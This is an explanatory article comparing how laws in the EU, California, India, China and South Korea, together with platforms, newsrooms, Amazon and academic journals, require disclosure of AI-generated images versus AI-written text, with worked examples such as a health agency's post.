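# Why AI-generated images must be labelled more often than AI-written text

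## What it means to disclose AI-generated content

Disclosing AI-generated content means telling people that a generative AI system made or altered it. Much of this content is hard to tell from human work. *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), a report from the US standards agency NIST, uses the broader term "synthetic content" for information that algorithms have generated or significantly altered, including text, images, video and audio.

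Many laws, platforms and publishers require a notice on realistic AI-generated pictures and recordings but require little or nothing for AI-written articles. Why the rules differ, and whether the difference is justified, depends on the kind of disclosure. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), the EU's AI Act requires AI companies to put hidden markings in both text and images, with hardly any difference between the two, but it requires a notice for human readers on far less text.

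### Labels, markings and notices

A visible label is a notice that a person can see or hear without tools, such as an icon in the corner of a video or a spoken line at the start of a recording. A machine-readable marking is a signal that the AI system places in its output for software to find. Some markings are watermarks, which are embedded in the content itself through tiny changes to pixel values or the choice of words. Others are provenance metadata, a signed record attached to the file that shows how the file was made and edited. An interaction notice lets people know that they are talking to an AI system, as when a bank puts "You are chatting with an AI assistant" above its chat window.

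People who work on the subject often call visible labels "direct" disclosure and markings "indirect" disclosure. Partnership on AI (2024), a nonprofit that brings together technology companies, media, universities and civil society groups, urged NIST to distinguish the two terms and show how one informs the other. Suppose an image generator writes a marking into a file and the user posts the picture on a social network. The network's software finds the marking and displays "AI-generated" beside the post. If the marking is lost before the software checks the file, no label appears. Markings are easily lost. In *Demystifying Generative AI Disclosures*, written for the privacy group EPIC, Villegas Bravo (2024) points out that a screenshot is enough to lose an image's metadata, and that copying and pasting does the same to text.

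A marking by itself informs very few people. The European Commission requires AI companies to supply a way to detect the marking, but somebody still has to use it. People must have the information by "first exposure", which the Commission interprets as the moment when a person decides to check where something came from and gets the result. A reader who suspects nothing never checks, so the Commission does not let a publisher who must show the audience a visible label rely on the marking already in the file.

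Interaction notices are easy to confuse with labels on text, because chatbots mostly produce text. Partnership on AI treats whether someone is dealing with a real human as a separate problem from where content came from, and Villegas Bravo leaves chatbots out of her analysis. If a chatbot answers a customer's question about a refund, the European Commission expects a notice. If an employee reads the chatbot's draft, approves it and sends it as the person handling the case, no notice is needed, though the customer may receive the same words. Counting chatbot notices as "rules on AI text" therefore makes the coverage of text look much better than it is. The notices apply only within the conversation, so they don't cover an essay that someone copies from the chat and publishes.

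### Who has to disclose

NIST divides the life of synthetic content into creation, publication and consumption, with different people involved at each stage. EU law distinguishes the provider, who supplies the AI system, from the deployer, who uses it professionally. Providers must design the interaction notice and the marking into the system, while deployers must add the visible label. That division makes sense because the company behind an image generator cannot know whether a given picture will appear in a news report or stay private.

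A studio that builds its own generator and publishes realistic fakes made with it is both a provider and a deployer, so it has to mark and label them. A company that orders an advertisement but has no say in how the agency uses AI is not a deployer, and neither is an individual designer who follows an employer's instructions.

The larger gap is private use. According to the European Commission, a person who makes a deep fake in a purely personal capacity and posts it on social media has no duty under the AI Act to label it. (EU law defines a deep fake as an AI-made or AI-altered image, recording or video, but not text, that resembles real people, things or events and would falsely appear authentic.) The AI system's provider must still mark the file. A platform that only carries other people's content is not a deployer either. Under the Act, the Commission can only encourage it to preserve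 markings and labels, although a separate EU law on digital services puts other duties on the largest platforms.

Sekwenz (2026), in *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?*, observes that platforms often rely on uploaders to declare AI use, for example by switching on a toggle. Under the digital services law, viewers can also be given tools to flag suspected fakes. But they may not recognise AI content reliably, and some will flag a genuine video because they dislike what it shows. A missing label is therefore only weak evidence that no AI was used. The uploader may not have declared it, the marking may have been lost, or nobody may have had a duty to label the content.

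### Process labels and harm labels

*Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of visible label. Process-based labels, such as "Generated using artificial intelligence", describe how the content was made. Harm-based labels, such as a warning that an image "could mislead people", address the content's potential to mislead.

Process labels and harm labels call for different labelling programmes. A process label belongs on everything that AI made, including harmless cat pictures, so whoever runs the programme may well want viewers to learn the origin but carry on sharing and commenting as before. Harm labels belong on far fewer items and are meant to reduce belief and sharing. A marking can show where a file came from, which is enough to apply a process label, but somebody has to judge the content before applying a harm label.

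David Rand, one of Wittenberg's co-authors, told MIT Sloan that a lot of AI-generated content isn't misleading, and that people are often misled by content made without AI. An old but genuine photograph of a riot, posted as if it were taken this morning, would pass every provenance check. NIST warns that technical proof of origin can create a false sense of trust in content that someone has taken out of context.

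Villegas Bravo thinks a process label should still work as a warning. In her view, the notice alerts the audience that the material may be false, and if trust falls as a result, the disclosure is doing what it should. Germani and Spitale (2026), in *Beyond "AI-Generated" Labels*, argue that this confuses origin with accuracy. They say people who treat the label as a measure of accuracy will distrust sound work done with AI and trust unlabelled material too much.

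Each side is right about some content. Viewers who learn that AI made a fake video of a politician's speech also learn that the politician never gave the speech. With an accurate AI summary of a council report, disclosure gives the reader at most a reason to check. The EU rule on deep fakes reflects both views. The duty depends partly on harm, since the item must be capable of passing falsely for authentic, but the deployer has to disclose only the process by which it was made.

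### How much AI makes content "AI-generated"

All of this assumes that people can tell AI-generated content from other content. They can at the extremes, but many cases fall in between.

A woman might write eight hundred words about a flood in her town, run a spell-checker, and have an AI tool smooth two clumsy sentences. The European Commission counts this as standard editing or minor alteration, which providers do not have to mark. If she then asks a chatbot to paraphrase the article, the facts are still hers, but the sentences and their order are largely the model's. She could instead give the chatbot six notes and let it draft the rest. Or she could ask in one line for an article about the flood and post the result, even though it describes a rescue she has never heard of.

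The Commission does not draw a very precise line between paraphrases that need marking and those that don't. Its general test is whether a change affects the meaning, style *or* intent of a text, but its example of a paraphrase that needs marking is one that changes style, structure *and* meaning. A rewrite that replaces every sentence but keeps every claim would need marking under the general test but perhaps not under the example. Translation is exempt, even though it replaces every word. The guidelines are not binding, so courts may draw the line elsewhere.

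The model took over the wording of that article at the paraphrase stage, but it became the source of the claims only in the final version, or earlier if she failed to check the draft made from her notes. The single label "AI-generated" would hide this difference.

Suppose she also photographed the flooded high street. She corrects the colours, sharpens the picture and crops it, which changes nothing of substance. She then has an AI tool remove a man at the edge of the frame. The European Commission mentions removing a passer-by as an edit that may be too slight to produce a deep fake, but it also lists removing people among the changes that require marking when they alter the meaning. If the man was strolling through water that barely covered his shoes, the flood looks worse without him. Next she raises the water to the window sills, and then she generates a scene of floating cars on a street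 that never flooded. Even colour correction can require marking if it darkens a picture so much that its message changes. A list of tools or editing operations can't sort these cases, because the same operation can be trivial in one picture and change the meaning of another. Sekwenz suggests asking whether AI "materially changes the communicative status of content", which is the right question, but answering it takes judgement.

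One response is to use more categories. Sekwenz describes two icons in the March 2026 draft of an EU code of practice. The "AI generated" icon was for content with no human-made elements and no human editorial control beyond the prompt, and the "AI modified" icon was for existing human work that AI had partly altered. The scene with the floating cars fits "AI generated" and the raised water fits "AI modified", but the article drafted from six notes fits neither very well.

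Germani and Spitale draw the more radical conclusion that a yes-or-no label misdescribes most work people do with AI tools. They imagine a newsroom that uses AI to transcribe interviews, summarise background documents and suggest headlines, after which editors choose, rewrite and check. It would be unclear which part of this work the label described. They also cite *Hypnocracy*, a book that the Italian author Andrea Colamedici published under the invented name Jianwei Xun. He later revealed that he had mixed output from the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude into his own prose, and said that nobody could now clearly separate the two.

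These cases are an argument against crude labels, but a much weaker one against disclosure itself. Even if the middle of the scale is unclear, the extremes are still distinct, and Germani and Spitale themselves distinguish fully automated output from the rest. Villegas Bravo wants the notice to name the synthetic part, so that viewers can tell a supermarket advertisement with an AI-generated jingle from one in which the shoppers are deep fakes. Such a notice is more informative but takes more work, because the publisher has to keep track of who or what did which part.

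From here on, "AI-generated text" means text whose wording comes wholly or substantially from a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. This includes the paraphrased flood article but not the spell-checked one.

### What disclosure is supposed to protect

Whether images should be labelled more often than text depends on what disclosure is for. People cannot check most of what they believe. Nobody has the time or capacity to master every subject, so everyone relies on the word and expertise of others, such as scientists and journalists (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*). Piovarchy and Siskind (2023) coined the term "epistemic health" in *Epistemic Health, Epistemic Immunity and Epistemic Inoculation* to describe how well a person, community or nation functions in matters of knowledge. *Epistemic Security for Crisis Resilience*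 (Seger, 2026) defines a related term, "epistemic security", as a society's collective ability to produce and handle reliable information.

Piovarchy and Siskind's notion is too broad to test a labelling rule against, since it covers everything from true beliefs to research funding. However, four parts of it can be measured.

- **Accuracy of belief.** Researchers can ask people factual questions with known answers, before and after they read or watch something.
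- **Ability to judge sources.** Can people tell a reliable source from an unreliable one, and do they have the information they would need to do so?
- **Diversity of independent views.** *Technohybridism* (2026), a paper on AI's effects on shared language and concepts, draws from social epistemology the result that communities reason better when they are diverse. Independence matters here as much as number. Ten articles from ten writers who all used the same model may amount to fewer than ten opinions.
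- **Warranted trust.** Trust should follow reliability. The same paper cites work by the cognitive scientist Dan Sperber and colleagues on how listeners adjust their trust to the competence and goodwill of sources they can identify.

On this account, the aim is warranted trust, which can mean trusting more or trusting less. A label that leads people to doubt a fabricated photograph makes their beliefs more accurate. But if the spread of such labels also leads them to doubt genuine photographs, or to believe anything unlabelled, warranted trust declines. With text, the harm could be slower and harder to see. Even if every AI-written article were true, readers could lose track of whose judgement they were relying on, or how many people had independently reached the same view.

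## How laws treat text and images

As of December 2026, the EU, California, India and China all have rules in force on AI-generated images, audio and video. They differ much more on text. India's rules and California's main law on the subject don't cover it. The EU requires a hidden marking in AI-generated text but a visible label on only some of it. China requires labels on both text and images.

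### The EU's AI Act

The Act's transparency duties are in Article 50, which has applied since 2 August 2026. A company that breaks them can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Article 50(1) covers conversations with AI systems, and Article 50(3) covers systems that infer people's emotions or sort them by bodily features. Article 50(2), on markings, and Article 50(4), on visible labels, cover published content.

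Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act applies to text as well as images, audio and video, but its exceptions cover more text than images. The European Commission's guidelines of 20 July 2026 exempt single words, image captions, data labels and computer code from marking. Providers have to do only what is technically feasible for each type of content. A voluntary code of practice from June 2026 includes technical rules for text.

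Under an amendment known as the AI Omnibus, providers had until 2 December 2026 to add markings if their systems were on the market before 2 August. That extension has expired, and it never covered visible labels or chatbot notices. For older material, the EU is stricter on text. A company that generated a deep fake in July 2026 doesn't have to label it. But if it generated an article in July and published it in September without checking it, the article may well need a label, because the duty for text depends on the date of publication.

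Under Article 50(4), deployers must label deep fakes. The Commission interprets that term broadly, to include pictures of invented people, places or events that could plausibly exist, whether or not the deployer meant to deceive anyone. Unimportant subjects count too. The Commission's examples include a picture that makes a product look better than it is and a video in which a synthetic chief executive congratulates the staff. Makers of films, satire and other evidently creative works must still disclose deep fakes, but they may do so in a way that doesn't spoil the work.

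Text needs a visible label only if it meets conditions that don't apply to pictures. It must be published to inform the public on a matter of public interest. The Commission regards text as published when a fairly large and open-ended set of unrelated people can read it, even if they have to pay. Memos on a company's internal network and messages to a small private group don't count as published. An AI-generated fantasy novel doesn't need a label either, however many people read it.

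"Public interest" is defined broadly. It covers politics, public services, justice, health, the environment and consumer safety, plus any economic, scientific or cultural development that people may debate. The Commission's examples include a lifestyle website's comparison of diets for a particular disease and a listed company's report to investors. Advertising copy and product descriptions do not count unless they make claims about matters such as health or sustainability. So a shop that advertises a lamp with a flattering AI-made photograph must label the photograph, but not the AI-written description underneath it.

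Established publishers can also avoid the label if a person has reviewed the text or an editor has exercised control over it, provided a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility, meaning ultimate legal responsibility for its publication. The Commission wants reviewers to know the subject and examine the substance, which includes at least checking the facts. A spell-check isn't enough, and neither is a review by a second AI system followed by a quick look from a human editor. The exemption lapses if somebody uses AI to change the substance of an article after the editor has approved it.

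That standard is demanding, but people outside the publisher can't easily tell whether an article meets it. An article without a label may be human work, AI work that an editor checked, or AI work that nobody checked and that should have been labelled. The publisher must make the identity and contact details of whoever is responsible easy to find. It can put these details in its website's terms and conditions, but the Commission doesn't accept the AI label there because users often don't read those terms.

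The exemption for text reviewed by an editor does not cover images. Even if an editor checks every detail of an AI-generated street scene against witness accounts, the picture still needs a label if viewers would take it for a photograph.

### California's AI Transparency Act

California's AI Transparency Act also took effect on 2 August 2026. A law amending it, SB 1000, took effect on 30 September, according to the bill tracker run by the news organisation CalMatters (2026).

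The Act defines a generative AI system as one that can produce synthetic content, "including text, images, video, and audio". However, its duties don't cover text, which lawmakers removed from the original bill. Where technically feasible, providers must put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio that their systems create or alter. The disclosure must give the company's name, the system and its version, the date and time, and a unique identifier. Since SB 1000, it must also show whether the system created the content or only altered it. Providers must also offer the public a free tool for checking files. A company whose chatbot writes articles and draws pictures is therefore subject to the Act only because of the pictures. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation.

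The Act originally applied only to systems with more than a million monthly visitors or users. SB 1000 removed that threshold, so small providers now have the same duties as large ones. But it also removed the duty to offer users a visible label, which the Act called a "manifest" disclosure. Californians who see a realistic fake may now get no notice unless the person who posted it or the platform adds one.

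From January 2027, an earlier amendment will require large platforms to check files for provenance data and tell users when it is there. This will have little effect on AI-written posts, because the Act doesn't require such data in text.

California's Act differs from EU law. It requires markings in images but not in text, and does not require visible labels on either.

### India's change of mind

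India came close to covering text. In October 2025 the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) proposed new duties for online intermediaries, which include social networks. Its draft, *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2025* (2025), defined "synthetically generated information" as information created or altered by computer so that it "reasonably appears to be authentic or true". The definition was not tied to a medium, and under India's Information Technology Act, information includes text.

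Large social networks would have had to ask users whether a post was synthetic, check the answer and label the post if it was. This would have applied to an AI-written claim about a vaccine as well as to a faked video of a doctor, but it was less clear how to label the written claim. MeitY wanted a visible label to cover at least ten percent of the display's surface area, and an audio notice to fill the first ten percent of a recording. Those measurements suit a picture or a sound clip, but a long article would have needed a very large banner.

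India's final rules, in force since 20 February 2026, cover only "audio, visual or audio-visual information". The material must also look real and portray a person or event in a way that people are likely to find indistinguishable from the real thing. The law firm Freshfields, in *India targets deepfakes and AI-generated content* (2026), notes that this definition excludes AI-generated text, although intermediaries still have their older duties concerning unlawful text. A platform may therefore have to take down a defamatory article, but it doesn't have to tell readers that AI wrote it.

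*India’s Synthetic Media Rules Build Enforcement on the Wrong Foundation* (2026), by the human rights organisation WITNESS, lists the restriction to audio and visual content among the recommendations that the ministry partly adopted, and calls these changes "genuine improvements". WITNESS had commented on the draft. The ministry also dropped the ten percent rule and excluded routine editing, which suggests that it removed text because the draft seemed too broad, rather than because it had found AI-written text harmless. In August 2026 a junior minister, Jitin Prasada, still named synthetic text among the threats from deepfakes, according to the Indian news agency IANS in *Govt strengthens framework to curb AI‑generated deepfakes; mandates faster takedown* (2026).

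The final rules require intermediaries whose tools can make synthetic pictures or recordings to label them clearly and prominently and, where feasible, embed permanent metadata. Social networks with more than five million registered users in India must also obtain a declaration from each uploader and verify it before publication, according to the government information portal Vikaspedia in *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2026*. A company that fails in these duties may lose its legal protection from liability for users' posts.

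### China's labels on text

China's labelling measures took effect on 1 September 2025. *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), an unofficial English translation in the AI law database AGORA, lists text first among the types of content the measures cover.

Companies that offer AI services must add "explicit" labels, which people can perceive, and "implicit" labels in the file's metadata. The duty to add explicit labels applies to services listed in earlier Chinese rules on "deep synthesis", including voice cloning, face swapping, and chat and writing services that imitate a human author. An explicit label on text can be a short notice or a common symbol at the beginning, middle or end. The company can instead put a conspicuous notice beside the text or in the interface, so one line on the chat screen may be enough. But if users can download or export the text, the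 file itself must contain a label.

Platforms and users have duties too. A platform must check uploaded files for implicit labels and tell its audience when it finds one. If it finds none but the uploader declares AI use, the platform must say that the content might be AI-generated. If the uploader declares nothing but the platform detects other traces of AI, it must describe the content as suspected AI material. Users who post AI-generated content must declare it, whether it is text or an image.

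Under the measures, an AI company may give a user a copy without the visible label if the user asks for one and the service agreement makes clear that the user is then responsible for labelling. The company must keep a log for at least six months. The measures have no exemption for text that an editor has checked.

China has brought a labelling duty for AI-generated text into force, which shows that leaving text out of such laws is a choice. This doesn't show that the labels stay on the text or help readers. China also controls online platforms much more tightly than the EU or California does, so a duty that can be enforced there may be harder to enforce elsewhere.

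### South Korea and the US states

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, falls between China's rules and the EU's. Companies that offer generative AI must tell users about it in advance and label its output, including text. A separate, stricter duty requires them to give a notice that users can clearly recognise when images, audio or video are hard to tell from reality. These duties apply only to companies that offer the AI, so someone who merely uses a chatbot to write an article doesn't have to label it. The government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

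Many US states have laws on deepfakes in election campaigns, and most of them concern pictures and recordings. Texas's 2019 law covers only video. Michigan's 2023 law requires a disclaimer on political advertisements that contain AI-generated images, audio or video. If a campaign uses a chatbot to invent a quotation from a rival candidate and prints it in a leaflet, neither law applies, though the rival might sue for defamation.

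### Notices about conversations

When lawmakers regulate AI text, they often regulate the conversation in which it appears. Article 50(1) of the AI Act requires that users be told, by the time a conversation begins, that they are interacting with an AI. No notice is needed when this is obvious, as with a coding assistant available only to professional developers. The Commission interprets "obvious" narrowly, as leaving almost no doubt.

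One prominent notice at the start is usually enough. The Commission expects reminders in riskier settings, for example when a system talks to children, gives health advice or acts as a companion. It rejects vague signals, such as calling the chatbot an "assistant". AI agents, which carry out tasks like making bookings or negotiating contracts, must also disclose whom they are acting for.

Since 2019, well before ChatGPT, it has been illegal in California to use an undisclosed bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. A newer law, in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to give a clear notice if a reasonable person would otherwise think the chatbot was human.

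These laws protect people who believe that a person is reading and answering their messages. Someone reading a newspaper column does not believe this, and may be mistaken only about who wrote the column.

One Californian rule comes much closer to requiring a label on text. Since January 2025, hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to write to patients about clinical matters have had to include a disclaimer, unless a licensed or certified health professional has read and reviewed the message. This exemption is similar to the EU's, but it applies on a much smaller scale and is clearer about who counts as a competent reviewer.

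The main duties in December 2026 are as follows.

| Jurisdiction | Medium | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Text, images, audio and video | Provider adds a machine-readable marking |
| EU | Deep fakes (image, audio or video) | Deployer adds a visible or audible label |
| EU | Published text on matters of public interest | Deployer adds a visible label, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility |
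| EU | Conversations with AI | Provider builds in a notice, unless the use of AI is obvious |
| California | Images, audio and video | Provider adds a hidden disclosure |
| California | Text | No general duty; notices for some bots and companion chatbots, and a disclaimer on unreviewed clinical messages to patients |
| India | Realistic images, audio and video | Intermediary adds a label and, where feasible, metadata; large platforms also obtain and verify a declaration from the uploader |
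| India | Text | No labelling duty |
| China | Text, images, audio and video | AI company adds visible labels and metadata; platforms check for them; users declare AI content when they post it |
| South Korea | All generative AI output | AI company notifies users and labels the output |
| South Korea | Realistic images, audio and video | AI company gives a notice that users can clearly recognise |
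| Texas and Michigan | Election material: video in Texas; images, audio and video in Michigan | Texas bans certain deceptive videos shortly before an election; Michigan requires a disclaimer on advertisements |

### A health agency's post under four laws

Suppose a public health agency posts an advisory about a flu outbreak on a large social network, with a picture of a crowded clinic. An image generator made the picture, which looks like a photograph. A chatbot drafted the advisory, and a press officer checked it.

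In the EU, the agency has to label the picture even though the clinic is imaginary, because such a clinic could plausibly exist. Real clinics are just as crowded that week, but the label is still required because viewers would take the image for a photograph of one of them. The agency might call the picture a creative illustration, but under the Commission's guidelines the informative purpose prevails when content is both creative and informative. A cartoon of a waiting room probably wouldn't have needed a label.

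The advisory is published text about public health, so it needs a label unless the exemption applies. The exemption probably does apply, because one of the Commission's examples is an AI-generated safety warning that a public official approves before it goes out. It is less certain that the press officer was competent to review the advisory, because a reviewer must have relevant knowledge of the subject. A press officer who compared the dates, symptoms and dosages with the medical team's notes would have a good case for the exemption, but not one who only improved the tone. If the check was good enough, the post goes out with a label on the picture but none on the advisory, even though the advisory is the part people will act on.

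In California, the Act requires the company behind the image generator to put a hidden disclosure in the picture, but it requires nothing of the agency. Viewers could check the picture's origin with the company's verification tool, but nothing prompts them to do so. The advisory contains no disclosure of any kind.

In India, the agency must declare the picture as synthetic when uploading it, and the network must verify the declaration and display a label. The advisory needs neither a declaration nor a label. The rules also require intermediaries to prevent some synthetic media altogether, including false portrayals of a real-world event "as having occurred" that are likely to deceive. The picture could fall into this category if viewers would think it showed actual overcrowding at a local clinic. Nanda (2026), in *Regulating Artificially Generated Media*, criticises the threshold as low and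 subjective, because a realistic depiction with a mere potential to deceive may be enough. A prominent label would presumably make deception less likely, but it is uncertain whether it would make the picture lawful.

In China, both the text and the image in the post need labels. The agency has to declare that they are AI-generated when it posts them, and the press officer's work doesn't change this. The measures don't specify how much a person must rewrite before a text stops being AI-generated, so it's unclear whether the text would still need a label if the officer replaced most of the sentences.

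The press officer's review of the advisory affects the agency's legal duties only in the EU. If nobody checks the advisory there, the agency must label the text as well as the picture. In California and India, the advisory carries no duties whether or not anyone checks it, and in China it needs a label either way.

If the agency sends the same material as a private email to a single doctor, the text is no longer published under EU law, so it needs no label even if nobody at the agency has read it. A newsletter open to any subscriber would probably still count as published. The picture still needs a label if it is attached to the email, because the duty to label deep fakes doesn't depend on publication. If an AI agent writes and sends the email and can deal with the doctor's reply, the doctor should learn at the outset that the correspondent is an AI system.

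In California, the picture still has a hidden disclosure, but the text doesn't. If a clinic had used AI to write to a patient about test results, and no health professional had reviewed the message, the separate rule on clinical communications would have required a disclaimer. In India, the social network's duties no longer apply, but the tool that made the picture should already have labelled it. In China, the agency has no platform to make a declaration to. If it exported the advisory from the chatbot as a file, that file should still contain a visible label, unless the agency asked for a copy without one.

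## How platforms, newsrooms and publishers treat text and images

Private rules can cover people the law doesn't, such as someone in the EU who posts a deep fake for fun. The large platforms, like most of the laws, require labels on realistic AI video and audio but not on AI-written text. Academic journals often refuse AI-generated images but accept AI-drafted text if the authors declare it, so their readers may see more notices about text than about images.

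### Video and social platforms

YouTube bases its AI disclosure rule on realism. Its *Disclosing use of GenAI content* explains that viewers want to know whether what they are watching or listening to is real. As of October 2026, creators must disclose AI content that makes a real person appear to say or do something they didn't, alters footage of a real event or place, or shows a realistic scene that never happened. They answer a question about AI use when they upload, and YouTube adds the label. YouTube may also add a label itself if the file contains provenance metadata or its systems detect AI. Creators who consistently fail to disclose can lose their videos or their place in YouTube's partner programme.

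YouTube does not require creators to disclose that AI wrote their scripts. Its original announcement, *How we're helping creators disclose altered or synthetic content*, classed scripts, content ideas and automatic captions as "productivity" uses, and the current list of exemptions adds outlines, titles and infographics. A creator who asked a chatbot for a false story about a hospital turning away wounded patients would not have to disclose the use of AI if she read the story to the camera, but she would if she generated footage of staff blocking the door. YouTube gives almost the same scene as an example of content that must be disclosed. Its general content rules apply to both videos.

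TikTok has a similar rule, introduced in 2023, that requires labels on AI-generated content containing realistic images, audio or video. The rule doesn't mention text. TikTok (2023) said the labels were meant to help viewers put a video in context and to prevent misleading content from spreading. The company told Fortune (2024) that AI can confuse or mislead viewers who don't know it was used. GearBriefly's *TikTok AI Labels* (2026), a guide for creators, described the rule as still in place in May 2026.

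Meta departs from the usual pattern in how it treats images. On Facebook, Instagram and Threads, it may require a label on photorealistic video and realistic-sounding audio, but it expressly exempts still images. Meta may still label a picture itself if its systems find a sign of AI in the file. If the software that made a convincing fake photograph left no such sign, the photograph can appear unlabelled without anyone breaking the rule. The requirement doesn't cover written posts either, although Threads consists largely of them and Meta's help page describes generative AI as a tool for making "images and text".

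Meta's disclosure rule is broader for ads about social issues, elections or politics. Advertisers must disclose AI-made or AI-edited images as well as video and audio, but they don't have to disclose that a chatbot wrote a slogan or a paragraph of argument.

Meta's labels grew out of a recommendation by the Oversight Board, which reviews the company's moderation decisions. According to Meta's *Labeling AI Content*, the board advised the company in February 2024 to label AI-altered media that could mislead, rather than remove it. The labels first read "Made with AI". According to *AI disclosure label* (Rijo, 2026), they appeared on genuine photographs that people had only retouched, and Meta changed the wording to "AI info" in July 2024 after photographers complained. Meta now puts the information in a menu instead of on the post if AI only modified the picture.

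The platforms also have different rules for AI voices. A creator who clones her own voice to narrate a video doesn't have to disclose this on YouTube. If she posts the same video as a reel on Instagram, she probably has to, because Meta lists realistic AI voiceovers as content that needs a label.

The 2023 framework for responsible practices from the nonprofit Partnership on AI defines synthetic media as visual, auditory or multimodal content, so it does not cover text-only articles.

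### Newsrooms

Newspapers are responsible for everything they print, and newsrooms have been much warier of AI text than platforms have. In August 2023, the Associated Press, the American news agency, issued standards for generative AI that told staff not to use ChatGPT to create publishable content and to treat anything a generative tool produced as unvetted source material. Staff also could not use generative AI to add or remove any element of a photograph, video or recording. The agency made an exception for AI-generated pictures that were the subject of a story, provided the caption labelled them as AI-generated.

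*Wired* magazine was stricter on text than on images. Its 2023 policy banned AI-generated text, even a few sentences of background, unless the use of AI was the point of the story. Its objections included errors, dull prose and the risk of plagiarism. The magazine would commission images from artists who used AI if they contributed a good deal themselves, and it promised to tell readers when it did so. It also refused to replace stock photographs with AI images, because many photographers depend on the income.

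Also in 2023, *The Guardian* required any significant AI-generated element of any kind to have a specific benefit, human oversight and a senior editor's explicit permission. The paper promised to be open with readers about any such use. All three organisations may have revised their rules since.

### Amazon's rule for books

Amazon applies the same disclosure rule to text and images. People who publish through Kindle Direct Publishing, its self-publishing service, must tell Amazon about AI-generated text, translations and images, including cover art. As of November 2026, Amazon's *Content Guidelines* class content as AI-generated if an AI tool created the actual words or pictures, "even if you applied substantial edits afterwards".

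Amazon requires a novelist who generates a draft with AI to declare it, even if she spends a year rewriting it. If she takes the whole plot from a chatbot but writes the sentences herself, Amazon calls the book "AI-assisted" and she doesn't have to declare it. Amazon is stricter than the EU about AI-generated text, because it requires disclosure even when the text is a translation or has been competently reviewed.

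In *Amazon's New Disclosure Policy for AI-Generated Book Content*, the Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation that had discussed the problem with Amazon for months, called the disclosure rule a welcome first step. But Amazon doesn't show the declaration on a book's page, so some buyers guess whether AI was used. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026) examined 863 critical reviews of 78 Amazon bestsellers and found that 4.4% raised the suspicion of AI authorship. For books about generative AI the figure was 35.1%, though this was based on only 37 reviews. Some reviewers of gardening books pointed to AI-made pictures or to authors who didn't seem to exist. The study recorded only what reviewers suspected, so it can't show how many of them were right.

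The Authors Guild has since tried labelling human-written books rather than AI-written ones. Its "Human Authored" scheme, whose launch Publishers Weekly (2025) reported, gives registered books an official mark and lists them in a public database. The mark indicates that a human wrote the text, which the Guild argues readers have a right to know. Authors choose whether to take part, so a book without the mark may still be entirely human work.

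### Academic journals

Academic publishers are the strictest about images. In June 2023 the journal *Nature* announced that it would not publish images, illustrations or videos made with generative AI. According to Artnet News, the editors said they needed to know where data and images came from to verify them, and also cited attribution, consent, privacy and copyright.

*Nature*'s publisher, Springer Nature, still generally refuses AI-generated images. Its *AI guidance for researchers, editors and reviewers*, current in November 2026, applies the ban to diagrams, drawings and cartoons as well as photographs, but not to tables, flow charts or simple graphs. Authors may use AI to help draft a paper, but not to write the whole manuscript, and they must describe its use in a declaration at the end.

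*Springer Nature journal policies* (2026), the publisher's risk framework of August 2026, forbids two uses of AI-generated text only when they are concealed. Authors may not generate their core research reasoning with a language model "without disclosure", or present AI-generated conclusions as human work. The framework's list of forbidden uses also includes photorealistic AI images, even when authors disclose them.

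Elsevier, another large publisher, sets different rules for images depending on their purpose in the paper. Under its *Generative AI policies for journals*, updated in June 2026, authors may use AI to generate explanatory images such as timelines and schematic drawings, with a notice in the caption. They may use it for charts only if the result comes directly from the data by a method others can reproduce. They may not use it to create or alter primary research images, such as microscope pictures, X-rays or photographs of patients. Even to adjust brightness and contrast, they must use established image software. Authors who use AI for text must name the tool and what they used it for in a declaration, which Elsevier prints in the article.

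In January 2023, *Science*'s editor-in-chief, H. Holden Thorp, wrote that authors could not use text, figures or images from AI tools. The journal has since allowed AI-written text but still bars most AI-generated images, according to *Science (AAAS) AI Policy*, a guide by Manusights, a company that sells manuscript checks. Authors must declare AI drafting and translation in the acknowledgments, along with the model's name and version. AI-generated images need permission from the editors, who may give it for papers about AI itself.

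A biologist could use AI to generate a simple schematic of a cell membrane for an Elsevier journal and say so in the caption. *Science* doesn't allow AI images that are only illustrative, such as this schematic, unless an editor agrees to an exception. It does let authors use AI to format a chart of their results if they declare it.

In January 2026, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose recommendations many medical journals follow, added a section on AI to those recommendations (ICMJE, 2026). *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing* applies the same rules to text and images. It asks authors, reviewers and editors to disclose which tool they used and why, and holds humans responsible for accuracy, attribution and permissions.

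Publishers disagree most about light editing, as the last column shows.

| Policy | AI-generated images | AI-drafted text | Language editing with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Springer Nature | Generally no, with a few exceptions | Declaration at the end of the paper | Declaration |
| Elsevier | Yes for explanatory images, with a notice in the caption; no for primary research images | Declaration in the published article | No declaration for spelling, grammar and punctuation; declaration for substantive changes to sentences |
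| *Science* | Only with the editors' permission | Declaration in the acknowledgments | No declaration |
| ICMJE | Same rule as for text | Disclosure of the tool and its purpose | No exemption in its AI section |

Springer Nature used to exempt AI copy-editing from disclosure and now wants authors to declare it, so the rules aren't simply getting lighter. Declaring AI use has become the norm for text. Of the 49 policies that Manusights' *Journal AI Policies in 2026* tracked in October 2026, 44 require authors to disclose AI use.

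### The reasons behind the rules

Platforms treat images and text differently mainly because their labelling rules apply to realistic content. Those rules leave out text, even when it is false, because a written story about a hospital can't be mistaken for footage.

The ICMJE is more concerned with accuracy. It warns that AI can produce authoritative-sounding output that is wrong, incomplete or biased, and it wants a person to check that output. An author can compare a generated sentence with the data and correct it, but checking cannot turn a generated microscope picture into a record of a real cell. Zhang (2026) gives a similar reason for Elsevier's rules in *Updated generative AI policies for journals*, separating conceptual diagrams from images that represent research evidence.

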